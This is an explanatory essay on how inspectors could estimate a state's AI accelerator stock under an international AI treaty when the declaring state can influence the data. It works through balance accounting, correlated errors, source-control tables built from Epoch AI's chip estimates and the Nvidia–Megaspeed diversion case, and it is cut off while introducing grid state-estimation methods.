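# Estimating a treaty party's AI chip stock when that party controls the data

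## What an inspector counts and why shared control of the data matters

AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic of machine learning, and companies use thousands of them at a time to train and run large AI models. They are costly, few factories can make them, and unlike algorithms they take up floor space and draw power. Most proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore rely heavily on the hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that physical assets are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. If the parties know how many chips each of them has, they can start to limit how those chips are used.

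The declaring state, whose chips are in question, reports a figure, and an inspector checks it. The inspector may be another party, an international body or analysts working for either, and will rarely be able to look at every chip. The inspector therefore relies mostly on what companies publish, what customs offices record and what analysts infer from the two. An inspector of the United States would depend a good deal on Nvidia and the large cloud companies, and an inspector of China on Huawei and the firms that manufacture for it. In both cases, the declaring state or its firms may be able to influence most of the evidence. If they alter all of it consistently, the estimates will all be wrong even though they agree with each other.

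### The stock, the unit and the balance

A state's chip stock is the number of AI accelerators it holds at a given date, whether installed, stored or in transit. One model of chip can do several times the work of another, so analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest treaty text so far, sets one H100e at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length gives the measure that US export rules also use, which for an H100 is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia's older A100, at 312 trillion operations per second, is about 0.32 H100e. The H20, which Nvidia cut down for sale in China, is about 0.15 H100e, so a million H20s add about 150,000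 H100e to a stock.

The unit ignores memory, which matters a lot for running finished models. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider operations per second more important overall. The unit also depends on how someone rates the chip's performance. For a chip that a state's own firms design and sell only at home, the rating may come from those firms' data sheet. If the data sheet understates performance, the counted stock will be too low even if every chip is declared.

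To estimate a stock, an inspector can keep a balance, much as an accountant does with inventory:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose a state begins the year with 1,000,000 H100e. Its factories add 400,000, it imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 150,000, so it ends the year with 1,500,000. The only difficulty is getting the five inputs right. The number scrapped is perhaps the hardest to verify, since a chip that leaves a data centre may have gone to a shredder or to a warehouse, and the paperwork can look the same.

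Small relative errors matter because one per cent of that closing stock is 15,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the amount of training computation their draft prohibits. At the same efficiency, 15,000 H100s would take less than a day.

### Agreements that would depend on the count

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and monitors nearly all AI chips. Article V covers any cluster above 16 H100e. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would give a technical body a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. Each party would update its register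 at least every 90 days. Parties would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Article VI adds monitoring of production, from the fabrication of memory and logic chips to final assembly.

The draft has a provision for every term in the balance above, though it does not write the balance out: the register supplies the opening stock, Article VI covers production, the transfer rules cover imports and exports, and the destruction certificates cover retirements. But the declaring state's own authorities would do much of the finding and listing, working from reporting duties, sales records and interviews while inspectors observed. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidating chips in declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country purposefully undermines its own effort.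 They fall back on intelligence gathering and on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site it suspects.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a different sort of rule, which governs how developers use chips. They describe six "layers" of verification, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. This approach still requires a count, because one subgoal is to verify that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations. A cheating state will target whichever subgoal it is most likely to defeat, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of declared chips would achieve little if undeclared ones were easy to keep. Baker and colleagues propose, among other remedies, tracking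 random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but they admit that chips already in circulation would be a challenge.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training, which splits one job among several sites, would let many small facilities act as one large one. Harack and colleagues make the same pessimistic assumption and conclude that verification has to reach small data centres too. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work.

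No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not exist. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue by November. The two governments also discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but according to VOA (2026) it was not yet in operation days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

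That meeting produced little that an inspector could use. Trump said the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a shift for a president who had opposed regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. A day earlier, Trump had rejected worldwide rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a Chinese state account in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. China's summary of the talks did not mention chips, and the White House had not yet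 published its own when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. As of 21 November 2026, neither side had publicly committed to declaring, counting or limiting its chips.

CNA reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Any treaty would have to settle whose stock such chips belong to. Article V of the MIRI draft assigns chips to the state with jurisdiction over them, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would count as Malaysian. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare the large clusters they use as well as those they own, which would also identify the tenant. If a state could choose between the two definitions, it could legally move chips out of its total.

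### When several estimates share an error

Suppose four analysts separately estimate the invented state's stock and all arrive near 1,400,000 H100e. How much their agreement should reassure an inspector depends on why the analysts might be wrong.

Some errors are made by only one analyst, such as misreading a delivery date or counting a server model twice. These errors can make an estimate too high or too low and tend to cancel, so averaging four estimates is better than relying on any one of them.

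Other errors, which engineers call common-mode errors, shift several estimates in the same direction because they share a cause. This can happen without bad faith. If all four analysts divide a company's revenue by an average price per chip that is 10% too high, all four counts come out about 9% too low. Averaging the counts doesn't remove the error, and comparing them doesn't reveal it, because they all shifted together.

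Statisticians have a standard way to discount such a group. Let each estimate have the same variance, σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the average of n estimates is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If the estimates were independent it would be σ²/n. Asking how many independent estimates would give the same variance leads to the effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

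With four estimates and r = 0.5, the effective number is 4/2.5, or 1.6, so the four analysts together provide less information than two independent ones would. Suppose a single estimate has a standard error of 100,000 H100e. Averaging four independent estimates would reduce it to 50,000, but averaging four with r = 0.5 reduces it only to about 79,000. Adding more analysts soon helps very little, because as n grows the effective number approaches 1/r, here 2, and the standard error never falls below about 71,000.

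An inspector should make this correction, but its value is limited because the correlation is hard to measure from the estimates themselves. The scatter among the estimates reflects only their private errors, not the error they share. To learn how large the shared error is, someone must at some point compare the estimates with a figure from outside the group.

The formula also assumes that the shared error arises by chance and is as likely to be high as low. Neither assumption holds in a coordinated falsification, where someone deliberately changes several sources so that they still agree with one another. Suppose the treaty caps the invented state at 1,400,000 H100e, but the state has 1,500,000. It lowers reported production by 60,000 and reported imports by 20,000, and raises reported retirements by 20,000. The balance now comes to exactly 1,400,000. Such an account can pass any test confined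 to the same figures (a later section gives the algebraic proof). The four analysts work from the falsified figures, so their estimates fall around 1,400,000 with the usual scatter.

If the shift is b, the expected squared error of the average is σ² divided by the effective number, plus b². More estimates shrink the variance term but do not change b². Setting r = 1 reduces the effective number to one, but this does not cover the worst case because the error of one honest estimate still averages zero. Four estimates that all rely on data controlled by a cheating state could be less informative than one honest estimate, and an inspector who treated them as equivalent to one would still be too confident.

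The state also chooses the size and sign of b. It can learn how large a discrepancy the inspector tolerates and stay just within that limit. Under a cap, it will want its stock to look small. Before a treaty that cuts every party's stock by the same percentage, it may prefer its stock to look large, so that it can later claim to have destroyed chips that never existed. A correlation measured over past years is a poor guide to this behavior, because the state may have had no reason to falsify anything before the treaty.

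Falsification on this scale could be hard to organise, because factories, customs offices, cloud companies and their auditors would all have to keep to the same story, and any of their staff might talk. Baker and colleagues rely on this to some extent, noting that forging financial documents gets harder when whistleblower programmes exist. This difficulty probably rules out some schemes, but how much protection it gives depends on how many people or organisations the state would have to direct separately, which may be far fewer than the number of published figures.

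### Correctness and completeness

The figures discussed so far were all reported by someone, but a declaration can also fail by leaving things out. Baker and colleagues ask that declarations be "correct and complete", and the two conditions call for different evidence. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should.

Iraq showed that inspectors can verify the nuclear material a state declares and still miss a secret weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, the agency's routine inspections concentrated on declared material and facilities. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared nuclear material there. After the Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers,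 and they uncovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover. The earlier accounts of Iraq's nuclear material had balanced because they left out most of the secret programme.

The IAEA's legal mandate arguably always covered undeclared material, but the agency lacked the information and access to look for it. In 1997 its board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors more of both. Outside help still mattered, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, as Baker and colleagues observe.

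A chip register could fail in the same way. Suppose it lists 1,400,000 H100e with correct serial numbers and addresses but leaves out another 100,000. An inspector who draws a thousand entries at random and finds every chip in its rack has good evidence that the register's entries are correct. The sample contains no information about the missing 100,000, because they are not in the register to be drawn. To test whether the register is complete, the inspector has to start from something outside it, such as a factory's output or an unlisted building.

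Control of the data matters most at the opening declaration. The MIRI draft would give a party 120 days to find and register its clusters, and the balance would run forward from there. A chip the state leaves out would never appear later as production or an import, nor as a retirement if the state keeps it hidden. The balance could therefore omit that chip even if every later entry were accurate.

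## Trace every figure to those who could change it

Before trusting an estimate, an inspector can work out how many organisations the declaring state would have to direct to falsify it. One way is to draw up a source-control table with a row for each number in the estimate. The columns record who first produced the number, who passed it on, who could alter it, what penalty deters them, and who else holds a copy.

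Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains its chip estimates in enough detail to fill in most of a table like this. Its data set covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon. Epoch built it to follow the industry rather than to police a treaty, so most of the weaknesses described below are not mistakes. They matter when someone uses the same numbers to estimate the chip stock of a state that may be cheating.

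### Filling in the columns

The list of inputs should include routine ones, such as average prices, each chip model's share of the total, and the performance ratings used to convert chip counts into H100e. Analysts often have to guess these, and a state may find a guess easier to influence than an audited account.

For each input, the inspector follows the citations back to someone who counted, invoiced or measured something. A newspaper that quotes an analyst got the number second-hand, and the analyst may have too. If the citations end at "analysts estimate" with no published method, the inspector should record the source as "unknown". It is probably safest to treat an unknown source as party-controlled, meaning that the declaring state or its firms can write, alter, withhold or steer its content.

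Steering is easy to miss because it doesn't require forgery. A company that shows a reporter one genuine but unrepresentative invoice may shift the price that every analyst then uses. The government also belongs in the "who could alter it" column wherever it could order a firm to change or withhold a figure.

The penalty column should include who would impose the penalty. A fine from the state's own regulator may stop a firm from lying for its own benefit, but is unlikely to stop one that lies on the state's instructions. Copies of a record also differ in how easily the state could reach and change them. The state can easily reach an auditor's file in its own capital. A foreign customer's invoice is harder to reach, and harder still to change if the customer filed it years before anybody proposed a treaty.

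The inspector then groups the rows by who could alter them. Ten inputs that one company controls count as one source, even if they appear in several publications. The grouping depends on which state is being inspected. Nvidia's accounts are party-controlled when the United States is the declaring state, but when China is the declaring state they are a foreign record of what China bought, at least for sales that Nvidia knew were going there.

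### Nvidia's chips, estimated from Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI therefore works backwards from the money:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × share of the chip model ÷ average price

Compute revenue is Nvidia's data-centre revenue excluding networking equipment. Epoch assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware rather than software or cloud services. It divides this hardware revenue among chip models based mostly on what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and takes prices from journalists, analysts and Nvidia itself.

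Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue for the year to January 2025. If 97% was hardware, 80% of that came from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), and the average price was $28,200, Nvidia sold about 2.8 million Hopper chips. Epoch does this calculation for each quarter, repeating it many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs to get a range.

Epoch then checks its estimates against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He has said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, excluding China, 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The Blackwell figure amounts to 3 million chips, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's adjusted figure, and Epoch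 suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set its Blackwell prices slightly high.

This is a useful check on Epoch's work, because a badly wrong price or a misread earnings call would probably show up as a larger gap, but it can't do much to check Nvidia, since both sides of the comparison come from the company. Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper chips brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. If Nvidia had wanted to hide a tenth of them, it could have reported 3.6 million chips and $90 billion, which also works out to $25,000 each.

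The two sides are also not fully independent, because Epoch raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement about volumes. The statement therefore helped set the model it was later used to test. Epoch is open about this, and using all the available information is reasonable for most purposes. But an inspector who wanted a real test would have to set the prices before looking at Huang's count.

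Prices may be the weakest point. Nvidia has no general duty to publish chip counts, so it could report its revenue truthfully and leave out volumes. If analysts then came to believe the average price was $27,500 instead of $25,000, they would divide the same $100 billion into 3.64 million chips, and the estimate would fall by about 360,000 even though every filing was true. This can only go so far, because many buyers know what they paid and the press reports some of their prices. Epoch also estimates Blackwell's price from its production cost, about $6,400 per chip. But that estimate assumes a gross margin of 75–80%, and the inspector would again be relying on Nvidia's accounts for the margin.

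### When a company's own count replaces an outside estimate

For Google's chips, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, the American company that supplies them to Google, and subtracts what other customers spent. The estimate comes from the seller's books instead of the owner's, so Google could not falsify it alone. But if the United States were the declaring state, both firms would be under its jurisdiction, and Broadcom's accounts would be independent only if the government did not interfere with them.

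In early January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, based on evidence about two large data centres, including satellite data. A month later Amazon announced that it had "over 1.4 million", and Epoch adopted that figure. A model built on the data-centre evidence gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's number is possible but near the bottom of the range.

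Epoch was probably right. The outside estimate depended on a rough guess about how many of the chips one customer, the AI company Anthropic, was using, and a company normally knows its own inventory better than outsiders do. But this is a reason to trust the company's figure only if the company is honest. The difference between 2.5 and 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is about 730,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rate, or nearly half the stock of the invented state in the previous section. An inspector who deferred to the declarer in the same way would discard the kind of discrepancy that outside evidence is gathered to find. It would be better to keep both figures in the table and ask Amazon to explain the gap site by site.

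### The component model is only partly a second count

Epoch also estimates how much of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity goes into AI chips. The estimates cover three inputs: logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut processors; high-bandwidth memory; and CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processors to memory. Readers who see this data set next to the sales estimates might take it for a second way of counting chips.

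The demand-side estimate depends partly on Nvidia's own accounts. Epoch AI takes the number of chips from its own sales data and calculates how many components they would have needed. For Nvidia, it adds unsold inventory, which it infers from the $21.4 billion on the company's balance sheet in January 2026. If Nvidia's reported revenue were false, the component estimate would be wrong by about the same proportion, so the sales and component data sets would still agree.

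The supply-side figures come from different sources. Epoch divides the wafer revenue reported by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion in revenue from 3-nanometre wafers, at $20,000 per wafer, gives about 400,000 wafers. Figures for 2025 from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, are 4–12% lower, depending on the quarter. Epoch takes packaging capacity from the trade publications SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes. For memory, it uses disclosures by the manufacturers SK Hynix and Micron, and market shares from the research firm Counterpoint.

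TSMC and SK Hynix are outside the United States, so an American attempt to falsify data would have the most trouble affecting this part of Epoch's work, though it gives only an upper limit on the number of chips. If Nvidia understated its sales, the wafers in the unreported chips would look like wafers used by phone and computer makers, which buy enough from the same production lines to hide the difference. Packaging is a tighter constraint because nearly all high-end AI chips need CoWoS. But Epoch's range for the end of 2025 is 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, about 7% either side of the middle, and a smaller shortfall could easily go unnoticed. TSMC's figures for deliveries to each customer would greatly reduce this uncertainty, but TSMC does not publish them.

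The inventory adjustment also shows that sales figures miss unsold chips. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same rated computing power as an H100, so sales totals omit about 700,000 H100e. Any of those chips that were in the United States would belong in the US chip stock.

With the United States as the declaring state, the table looks like this:

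| Input | First produced by | Passed on by | Who could alter it | Penalty | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's compute revenue | Nvidia's finance staff | Quarterly reports | Nvidia; US government | US securities law | Auditor; customers |
| Split among chip models | Nvidia's sales staff | Executives on earnings calls | Nvidia; US government | US securities law, though vague remarks are hard to prove false | Customers; server makers |
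| Average prices | Buyers and sellers | Journalists; analysts; Huang | Nvidia and large buyers, by choosing what to reveal | Little for misleading a reporter | Every buyer, including foreign ones |
| Chips shipped (used as the check) | Nvidia's shipping staff | Huang | Nvidia; US government | US securities law | TSMC; server makers in Taiwan |
| Unsold inventory | Nvidia's finance staff | Balance sheet | Nvidia; US government | US securities law | Auditor; warehouses |
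| Advanced wafer revenue | TSMC | TSMC's quarterly reports | TSMC; US government only through pressure on TSMC | Taiwanese and US securities law | Auditor; customers |
| Packaging capacity | Unknown, probably TSMC and its suppliers | SemiWiki; TrendForce; DigiTimes | Unknown | Little | TSMC |
| Memory sales | SK Hynix; Micron | Company reports; Counterpoint | SK Hynix; Micron; US government in Micron's case | Korean and US securities law | Memory buyers |

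Nvidia alone controls the revenue, the split, the shipment count and the inventory, and it has some influence over prices. These five inputs make up nearly all of the Nvidia estimate. To falsify them consistently, the government might need Nvidia's cooperation and its auditor's silence. The foreign copies in the last column are the main obstacle to falsification, but nobody has yet compared them with Nvidia's figures.

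### Huawei, through analysts

Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading AI accelerators designed in China. Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from other analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B model and 653,000 of the stronger 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000.

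Epoch settles on roughly 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the other sources and knows the industry well. After allowing for uncertain specifications and unit counts, Epoch estimates 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

That interval is narrower than the disagreement among the analysts. At the conversion rates implied by Epoch's own results, Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 H100e, well below the bottom of the interval. The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would be at most about 150,000 H100e. The interval therefore describes Epoch's uncertainty assuming SemiAnalysis is broadly right. Epoch may well be right to assume this, but an inspector should know how much the interval depends on one firm.

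It is hard to say who could have steered these estimates. The analysts presumably have contacts in factories, among suppliers and at Huawei's customers, and most such people work under Chinese jurisdiction. If three analysts spoke to the same few suppliers, their estimates are not independent. Only the analysts could clarify this, and they have good reasons to protect their contacts. It would help if each analyst described the type and location of their sources in a confidential interview, without naming them.

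The Commerce Department's figure is an outlier, but it deserves attention. Epoch thinks it may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would explain much of the gap, since Huawei also relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported memory. But if China is the declaring state, this is the figure in the group that Beijing is least likely to have shaped. Washington has its own interests, however, and may want to show that its export controls work. Since the other figures may share an origin, an inspector should be wary of rejecting this one because it disagrees with them, and should ask Commerce what it counted.

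### Cambricon, through one annual report

Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, and its annual report discloses far more. The company reported producing 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. It also reported that production had grown by 409.84%, from which Epoch AI calculated that it made about 25,042 chips in 2024. Epoch subtracts an estimated 7,204 small chips for devices outside data centres from the 2025 sales, and so estimates that Cambricon sold 110,232 units of the Siyuan 590, its main AI accelerator, that year.

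These numbers are more precise than Huawei's but may not be more reliable, because they come from arithmetic on one document. Total sales in 2024 work out at 38,943 chips, 13,901 more than production. Epoch assumes that all 25,042 chips produced were Siyuan 590s, because analysts had estimated 25,000 to 26,000, and attributes the other 13,901 to the small chips. That is plausible, since data-centre products brought in nearly all the revenue. But some of the difference could be older stock, and the published figures don't show how much.

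Epoch has a cross-check here too. Cambricon's largest customer accounted for 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. Observers believe this was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and press reports say that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of the total. The match is some evidence that Cambricon didn't falsify its figures on its own. It is weaker evidence against falsification directed by the Chinese government, because ByteDance and the manufacturer, SMIC, are also Chinese companies.

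The performance rating adds more uncertainty than the count does. Epoch uses a press report of 512 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which makes one Siyuan 590 equivalent to 0.26 H100e. A Bernstein figure implies 0.28. A photograph, reportedly of a slide from a co-founder's talk, gives 345 trillion on 16-bit numbers, or 0.35. The chips sold in 2025 are therefore equivalent to about 29,000 to 38,000 H100e, depending on which specification is right. If the company that designed the chip also supplied the specification, an inspector would do better to obtain a few chips and measure their performance.

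With China as the declaring state:

| Input | First produced by | Passed on by | Who could alter it | Penalty | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips made | Huawei and its factories | SemiAnalysis; Bernstein; press | Huawei; its suppliers; Chinese government | Little | Foreign suppliers, for imported parts only |
| Ascend performance | Huawei | Published specifications; analysts | Huawei; Chinese government | Little beyond annoyed customers | Anyone able to buy and test a chip |
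| Commerce's Ascend total | US Commerce Department | Official statement | US government | Loss of credibility | Unknown |
| Cambricon chips made and sold | Cambricon | Annual report | Cambricon; Chinese government | Chinese securities law | Auditor; SMIC; customers, mostly in China |
| Siyuan 590 performance | Cambricon | Bernstein; press; photographed slide | Cambricon; Chinese government | Little | Anyone able to buy and test a chip |

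Epoch's intervals for both Chinese and American chips cover uncertainty about prices, specifications, margins and unit counts, but not deliberate falsification. The 90% confidence in an interval of 450,000 to 620,000 therefore applies only if nobody has tampered with the sources. Widening the interval by a fixed percentage would not solve this, because the state chooses the size of a deliberate error.

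### How much securities law helps

Nvidia and Cambricon are publicly listed, so they can get into serious trouble for lying to shareholders. In the United States, chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify quarterly and annual reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Investors can also sue, and short sellers profit from exposing fraud. These deterrents make Nvidia's reported revenue one of the more reliable figures in either table, as long as the risk is a company misreporting on its own behalf.

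A treaty creates a different risk, because the government that enforces the law may itself want the false figure. US law has a provision for something close to this. Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act normally requires companies to keep accurate books and sound accounting controls, but it lifts that duty from a company cooperating with a federal agency on a national-security matter if the agency head has issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. The exception doesn't permit a company to deceive its investors, but it could leave an auditor with books that are legal yet incomplete.

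Chinese law is a weaker deterrent. A listed company that publishes false information faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, about 0.15% of Cambricon's 2025 data-centre revenue. Responsible executives can also go to prison. Disclosure rules exempt state secrets, so if Beijing classified the country's chip production, Cambricon could legally stop publishing its unit counts, leaving an inspector without them.

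Huawei has no listed shares. It publishes an annual report and has sold bonds in China, which brings some disclosure duties, but no shareholder can sue it over a wrong number of Ascend chips. A supplier who gives an analyst a false number risks even less. Judged by these legal risks alone, the Huawei row is clearly less reliable than the Cambricon one.

The Huawei estimates disagree by a factor of four, which suggests that nobody has coordinated them yet. Cambricon's figures are consistent with each other, but they would be even if the annual report had been carefully falsified. If the Huawei estimates suddenly converged after a treaty was signed, an inspector would want to know why before relying on them.

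### What Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed were worth

A vendor's word also matters when an inspector asks where exported chips ended up. Huang's totals of 4 million and 3 million exclude China, but that exclusion is only as accurate as Nvidia's knowledge of what its customers did with the chips. If a company in Singapore bought chips and passed them on to China, they would be missing from the count of China's imports but would still be counted in someone else's stock.

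Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the most thoroughly reported test of such knowledge. A New York Times investigation of October 2025, as summarised in 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, reported that the company split off from a Chinese games and cloud business in 2023 and in about a year bought roughly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. US officials visited a data centre of its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in September 2024 and found some of the chips still in their boxes. They suspected that chips were going to China but had no firm proof.

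The official account came later, in a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises it. Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents made an on-site check with Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*), so they did not assert that Megaspeed had broken the law.

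Nvidia's public assurances over the same period, listed in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, were much firmer. On 17 May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 20 November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had followed up every concern, repeatedly tested and sampled data centres around the world, and found no diversion. He has also said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips.

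By November 2025, Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's no-sell list for five months. That doesn't contradict the public assurance, since a company may stop selling to a customer as a precaution without having found anything. But an inspector who had only the assurance would have missed the most informative thing Nvidia knew, that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. It isn't clear that Huang knew of the listing then. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had made the listing and that he could not recall when he learned of it. Asked about his earlier denial, he said that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

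Events after the listing are still in dispute. The New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, directly from Nvidia or through third parties, and that the chips then went to China. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. Both claims appear in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If Nvidia is right, an inspector cannot rely on a vendor's no-sell list to show what the vendor stopped shipping, and would need the shipping records and the permission itself.

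Reuters has since obtained internal Megaspeed records covering 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in all. AsiaOne carried the report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Putting that total into an estimate of China's chips would be a mistake, because it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, and the documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

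Individual entries may be more useful. Two of them, for a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, cover 615 systems for $2.12 billion and 440 systems for $1.52 billion. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price analysts quote for an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were these racks, the entries cover about 76,000 chips, though both amended the same agreement and may overlap. The customer would have used the chips in data centres abroad. Comparing such entries with the server maker's deliveries would test Nvidia's assurances better than asking Nvidia again, and an inspector could do this.

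The Commerce Department's role in the case is disputed. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused it of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reports. In a joint statement, Commerce and Justice credited the investigation to Commerce's work under Secretary Howard Lutnick and pointed to 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. The dispute matters to an inspector because Commerce holds a copy of Nvidia's sales records. That copy offers some protection against a dishonest company, but very little if the United States is the declaring state, because Commerce is part of its government.

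On 23 November Washington put Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted chips in breach of US rules. Huang testified to both houses of Congress in early December. He told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). But he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips (The Korea Times, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

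Nvidia may have been wrong without being dishonest. Dan Traficonte, who studies US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have tracked its chips as well as possible and still missed diversion by a sophisticated customer. But Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing from the general counsel that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

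The source-control table should list "no diversion found" as a claim by Nvidia's staff, not as a fact supplied by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The staff based the claim on visits to data centres, and the customers who ran those sites could influence what the staff saw. Huang passed it on, perhaps without knowing about the no-sell listing. Before using the claim, an inspector would want the dates of the visits, the names of whoever chose the sites, the serial numbers recorded there and every no-sell decision Nvidia made in the same period.

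## Find the false accounts that would pass every consistency check

Before looking for better evidence, an inspector should work out which false accounts the existing checks would miss. A source-control table shows which figures the declaring state could change, but not which changes would go unnoticed, since many combinations would make the figures inconsistent with each other.

Power engineers have studied almost the same problem. An electricity grid's control centre estimates the condition of the whole network from meter readings, some of which may be wrong because a meter has failed or someone has tampered with it. The engineers' algebra also works for chip accounts, within limits.

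### The measurement model and the residual test

The engineers' model has one line:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m figures that the inspector receives, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that the inspector wants to estimate. H is a grid of coefficients with a row for each figure and a column for each unknown. Each coefficient is the amount by which its row's figure rises when its column's unknown rises by one. The last term, e, is the list of honest errors in the figures.

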